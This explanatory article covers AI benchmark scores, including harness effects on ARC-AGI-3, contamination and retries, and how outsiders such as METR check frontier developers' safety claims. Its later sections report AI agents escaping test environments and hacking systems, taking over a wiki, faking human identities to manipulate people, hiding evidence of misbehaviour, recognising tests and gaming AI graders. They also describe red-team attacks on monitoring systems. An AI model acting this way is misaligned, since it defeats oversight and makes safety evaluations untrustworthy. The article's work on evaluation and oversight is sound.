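The definition of the score matters too. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up, of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra on an internal test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis got 51 percent on its own test, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Artificial Analysis takes only the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. A model that answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, answered 51 wrongly and declined 49 would score 51 percent on that measure, although only 5.1 percent of its responses were wrong. It's unclear how much of the gap this explains. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune that OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of questions in its test.

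### One model, 100 percent and 70 percent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games made by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests of general reasoning. Each game shows the player a grid of colored squares and a set of legal moves, but not the rules or the goal. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model scores 100 percent if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

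A score of 100 percent is well above what a typical person achieves, because the baseline leaves out players who never finished a level, and about half of those who finished needed more actions than the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3 percent when ARC Prize also tested it with a different setup. The setup, often called a harness, is the software that shows the model the grid, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. In the standard setup, the model keeps only what it writes down and can't go back to its earlier private reasoning. The other setup, the "provider adapter", uses features of OpenAI's service to preserve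 that reasoning from move to move and to condense long conversations.

The second setup came from a dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the games that ARC Prize keeps from the public. OpenAI looked at the model's attempts and found that the official software discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. ARC Prize replied that it uses one setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

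Both had a point, and ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7 percent score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page. It is presumably the adapter score, though the page doesn't label the setup.

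The 70.3 percent score is evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with other companies' models under the same conditions, where it scored lower than Claude Fable 5.2. That score is more relevant to a company that plans to run several companies' models through the same simple software. If a company plans to use OpenAI's own features, which TNW notes are open to any developer, the 100 percent score is more relevant because it is evidence of what a customer could get from the model with those features.

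The setup can affect a model's score more than its reasoning effort does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 12 runs, covering six levels of reasoning effort in each setup. The model scored 96.7 percent for $23,457 with the adapter and no reasoning effort, but 62.7 percent for $26,098 with the standard setup and maximum effort. This suggests that most of the points it lost in the standard setup were due to forgetting what it had worked out, rather than to the difficulty of the games.

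Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other can mislead readers. Many news outlets, including TNW by its own admission, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement. The *Results* page makes the same mistake easy by listing 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in one column, though ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page explains the two setups.

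Neither score settles Brockman's claim about AGI. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of each game. He thought the key question was how robust that ability is.

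### Best attempts and special versions

Zeng and colleagues wrote a setup in which the model expresses the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what happens and then uses it to plan. Two Claude models together scored 99 percent on the public games this way. Part of that came from second chances. One model played first, the other replayed any game with a score below 80, and the higher score counted. The team says so openly, but such a rule can raise a score a lot. If a model wins a game half the time and its attempts are independent, keeping the better of two gives:

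1 − 0.5² = 75 percent

More computing can have a similar effect. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on an earlier ARC test with 6 samples per task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It scored 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples and 172 times the computing, a figure Willison (2024) quotes from the test's creator, François Chollet. Customers never got that system, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that the o3 on sale the following year was a different version with less computing available.

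When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high rank on LMArena, a leaderboard where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation and that the public couldn't download. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. TNW reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

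After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI raised the published ExploitBench score of a cheaper model, Sol, from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. The higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that Sol's customers can't buy. Fortune's Emily Forlini found this by comparing archived copies of the announcement, in which five figures had changed. A rival's FrontierMath score went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise one.

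### Had the model seen the answers?

A student who has seen the exam paper gets a better mark without knowing more, and the same goes for a model. Suppose it can really solve a share a of the problems, and has memorized the answers to a share m of all of them. If the two are unrelated, then:

score = a + m × (1 − a)

If a is 60 percent and m is 25 percent, the score is 70 percent. Testers can detect the difference between a and the score by using problems the developer has never had access to. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that this is why ARC Prize reports top scores only on tasks it doesn't publish.

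FrontierMath's problems were secret too, but Epoch AI, the research organization that built the benchmark with OpenAI's money, gave OpenAI access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only around the time OpenAI announced o3's record score of about 25 percent, in December 2024. After criticism, Epoch AI said in January 2025 that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a set OpenAI wouldn't see. That April, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 percent. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI may have used more computing power in its test.

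OpenAI's models have since become much better at mathematics, and leaked answers can't be the main reason. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and later in 2026 other models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had those answers beforehand, so they couldn't have leaked. Open problems are the ideal test in that respect, but they don't give a success rate unless the developer also reports how many problems its models tried and failed to solve.

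Leaked or familiar questions may matter more in other fields. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the Italian software company noze, reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have remembered the old flaws, or the new ones may have been harder to exploit. To tell which, testers could give both versions to human experts, or to a model trained before the old flaws became public.

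### Scores on paid work

Officers can check a gunshot detector's alert by looking for casings or a victim. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is whether a customer would accept its work. Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure this in October 2025 with the *Remote Labor Index*, which uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time met that standard on six projects, or 2.5 percent.

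With 240 projects, a score of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so one model's small lead over another could be luck. If a developer publishes its own model's score, a buyer should also ask who judged the work and whether the judges knew which model had done it.

A high score on puzzle games or mathematics is weak evidence that a model can complete a freelance project, so a customer who wants finished work should give more weight to a measure like this one.

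The index has its own biases. It takes as its standard freelancers' work that had already satisfied a client, and it doesn't measure how often a second freelancer would match that work. The agents can't ask the client questions during a project. Work that somebody could fix in ten minutes fails just as useless work does, so the index may understate how much a model helps a person who checks its output.

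Evidence from everyday use is much less systematic. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and found most of them negative, despite its excellent scores. He thinks it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which is a reason to ask who marks a benchmark. But people who post about a new model aren't a random sample of its users, and their impressions can't establish an error rate, just as police officers' impressions of ShotSpotter couldn't.

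A buyer can get better evidence from its own records. It could take 100 past jobs that the developer has never seen, give each to two models, and have staff judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Only the jobs where one model succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If there are 24 of those and one model wins 18, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 2 percent of the time.

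### Easier and harder than with gunshots

An outsider can check a model's test score far more easily than a gunshot detector's accuracy. Testers can rerun the same game with only the setup changed, but a city can't replay last year's shootings to a new set of microphones. The game also records whether the player won, so nobody has to search a street for evidence. Each run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000, comparable to the $48,000 estimated for testing a gunshot detector with planned gunfire and fireworks. Outsiders can also examine individual failures. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and reasoning records studied by the nonprofit ARC Prize, which then released its tools for analyzing them.

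The results of checking a frontier model go out of date sooner than those of a gunshot detection audit. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 Sol in September, and GPT-6.2 in November. New York's auditors published their report on ShotSpotter a year after the period it covered. After a similar delay, a customer of OpenAI would be using a different model from the one tested.

A benchmark also can no longer rank models once several of them score almost 100 percent. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's private games rose from 0.51 percent in March 2026 to 100 percent in November, and ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027. When testers make a benchmark harder, old and new scores are no longer comparable. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index in September. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) suggests that the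 same model was at about 57 by November, after changes to the index.

The biggest difficulty is the range of tasks. A gunshot detector has one question to answer, but people use the same AI model for contracts, code and medical advice, and its error rate depends on the mix. Suppose a model succeeds at 95 percent of letters and 40 percent of spreadsheets. For an office whose work is 80 percent letters, the overall success rate is:

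0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 percent

For an office with the opposite mix, the figure is 51 percent. The developer can't know which office is reading its advertisement, so each office would have to weight the results by its own mix of work. It can do that only if the developer publishes a separate score for each kind of task.

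## Checking a frontier AI developer's safety claims from outside

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark on any model they can buy access to. A developer's safety claims are harder to check, because many concern models it hasn't released, how its staff use them, and what happened when one misbehaved. To check these claims, outsiders need either the developer's permission or a law that requires it to give them access, and so far most have relied on permission.

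### Who checks, and on whose terms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published many of the outside reviews. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and announces that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks.

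Donors pay for most of METR's work, and the UK institute is one of its funders. METR says it takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. A developer therefore can't stop a review by refusing to pay for it, but it can refuse access.

It can also limit what METR publishes. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under confidentiality agreements, with no right to disclose what it found. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to call that work an audit. The terms have varied since, as four engagements from 2026 show. These are described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) and METR's summary of it; a pre-release evaluation (METR, 2026); *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's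 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026); and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

| Subject | What METR could examine | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI agents inside four companies | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | Approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed |
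| Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The company's internal version of the report | Veto or redact it (Anthropic did neither) |
| Speed of Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

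### Is AI doubling the pace at Anthropic?

The last of these assessments tested a claim that has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them, so the policy sets a threshold for this speed-up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

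METR worked on the question from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic supplied scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself. Like ShotSpotter's auditors at Edgeworth, METR worked from the company's numbers, but it could also question the people who produced them.

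Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits the limit to well-specified tasks, which is important because those tasks have answers that somebody can grade and much of research doesn't.

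The published part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model:

speed-up = yearly rise in the index since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before then

METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4.

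The calculated speed-up depends as much on the baseline as on recent progress. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterward, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal pace was 13 points a year, the speed-up would be about 1.5 times. METR acknowledged that a slow period might have exaggerated the later increase. It also based its conclusion partly on evidence that the public can't see.

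METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2 to the power of 0.8. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depends partly on how the threshold is interpreted. If AI alone must double the pace of progress, a factor of 1.7 is too low. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reads the policy as requiring only that total progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, and she thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

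Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure for their own productivity. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't have to conflict with a doubling. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better methods. If only labor speeds up:

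speed-up in finding better methods = √(speed-up in labor)

A 12-fold gain in labor would make the search for better methods about 3.5 times as fast. Total progress would speed up by less, because it also depends on the size of training runs.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public version of the August report with the private one. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

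"Not yet by a factor of 2" would be equally true of 1.97 and 1.2, so readers couldn't tell that the company was close to its own threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. METR (2026) had been harsher about the February report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk.

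Anthropic changed its position days after the November assessment. It had said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have helped, but it doesn't establish that METR caused the change.

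### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

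Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that the secrecy was necessary because the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing those details would make matters worse if rapid acceleration is dangerous. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot separate the two motives.

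Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's forecast for mistakes. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted version could also check METR's reasoning without publishing Anthropic's methods.

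### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who will talk to it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

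Nobody outside has published the messages, so we can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to punish real leaks. But if employees don't know in advance what they may tell an evaluator, the cautious ones will say little, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. A written agreement between the company and the evaluator could list what staff may share and through which channel. OpenAI's cooperation with METR remained public. On October 22, METR announced the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

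### What the law can compel

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to TNW. The Commission can also appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code, a right METR does not have.

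An early test of the Commission's powers may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest before a model goes on sale, which is when METR's assessment was most useful.

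California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The Act doesn't require an outside audit. It protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report them only to a private evaluator such as METR. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

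### Levels of access and assurance

Several proposals would make outside checks more systematic. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest that an outsider regularly check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. They describe minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of these reviews. The reviews would help with disputes like the one over Anthropic's threshold, but they can't correct a policy that is too weak.

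*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much access evaluators have to the model, how much information they get about it and how much time they have. It defines three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, with minimal information from the developer. At the highest, they can examine its inner workings and get comprehensive information. METR's work shows why it helps to report access, information and time separately. METR had Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. For the acceleration study, it had eleven weeks and much more internal information, but no hands-on access to the unreleased models.

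Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade how much confidence an audit deserves. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" range from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An assessment based on records the company chose to supply can't reach the top level, however good the evaluators are.

Giving evaluators deeper access carries a security risk because they would hold information that rivals and governments want. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators who work on the developer's own equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does, need to take away less information.

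### Applying the lessons from gunshot detection

An error log helps only if somebody notices the errors and writes them down. SoundThinking counted few false alerts because police rarely reported them. AI developers have had similar gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its safety classifiers that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. Evaluators should therefore see raw logs, including near misses, and not just the incidents a company has classified as serious. Unlike gunshot sensors, AI systems may also hide their own errors. METR warns that they have started covering up evidence of misbehavior, so the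 log has to be out of the model's reach.

METR does well on financial independence, one of the three kinds of independence that the software standard IEEE 1012 requires, and it controls its own methods and conclusions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also thinks METR has too few people and points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

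The last objection is the most serious, because an evaluator that fears losing access may soften its criticism. There is some evidence against this so far. METR published its harsh review of the February report in May, and Anthropic later gave it more access. But that access depended on the company's goodwill. A fixed term of access that the developer can't cut short would make the arrangement more credible, as would a second evaluator with different personal and professional ties.

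METR has more freedom to publish than it had under its early confidentiality agreements, but Anthropic still decides which of its own information counts as secret. In a ShotSpotter contract, a city could let the vendor identify trade secrets without letting it block publication of the results. A similar rule for AI could send disputed redactions to a neutral expert, who would weigh the harm of each disclosure against its value to readers.

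Enforcement is still the weakest part of outside checking. New York's auditors could publish unwelcome findings but could not make the police change the contract, and METR can't make a developer do anything either. Anthropic wrote the threshold, interprets it and decides what to do after crossing it. Regulators could require a developer to answer an evaluator's findings by a fixed date, and give someone other than the developer the power to delay a release if the answer isn't good enough.

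### When the model recognizes the test

An AI model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, whereas a firecracker sounds the same in a test as outside one. Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developer intends, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in such an evaluation.

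This weakens otherwise reassuring results. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 scenarios of a test. If they are a fair sample of real use, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3 percent of the time. But if it considered the possibility of a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it acts without that thought:

1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2 percent

On those 40 scenarios alone, the misbehavior rate could be as high as about 7 percent. Counting only those scenarios is pessimistic, because a model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and a model that often suspects a test in real use may behave well there too. But a model could also take the possibility into account without writing it down, in which case fewer than 40 scenarios would be informative.

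ShotSpotter's reviewers could recognize a test too, and the remedy was to mix known sounds into their ordinary work. Evaluators can do something similar by building scenarios from real tasks staff have given the model. But a realistic test of misbehavior must offer the model something worth misusing, so the test is either easy to recognize or dangerous. Police can test gunshot detection safely by firing into a bullet trap, but Moody reports that during a security test by the UK institute itself, AI agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people.

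### Failures that leave no record

Police respond to hundreds of ShotSpotter alerts a day, and each one gives officers a street to search. The failures that worry AI safety researchers most, such as a model permanently escaping its developer's control, would be rare and might happen only once. An auditor has no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and can't wait for some because the audit is meant to help prevent them.

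More testing can't fill the gap. After 10,000 realistic trials without a serious failure, an evaluator could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below about 0.03 percent. At a million similar tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to 300 serious failures. Smaller incidents, like the wiki takeover, help evaluators understand how a model might cause harm, but nobody knows how many of them to expect for each catastrophe.

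Evaluators therefore argue from the conditions that a disaster would require. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined what harmful actions AI agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would get the opportunity. If an outsider can show that agents lack the ability, the motive or the opportunity, the risk is low even without a track record. Ability is becoming harder to rule out. The August risk report relied on task-based tests of research ability that models had largely mastered, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Motive is also hard to judge when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

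Opportunity is easier to test, since an evaluator can play the part of the misbehaving model and see whether the company's monitoring catches it. METR did this at Anthropic in March 2026 and later at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses at both. Like a live-fire test, the exercise can be repeated after each fix, but it covers only the attacks that the evaluators think of.
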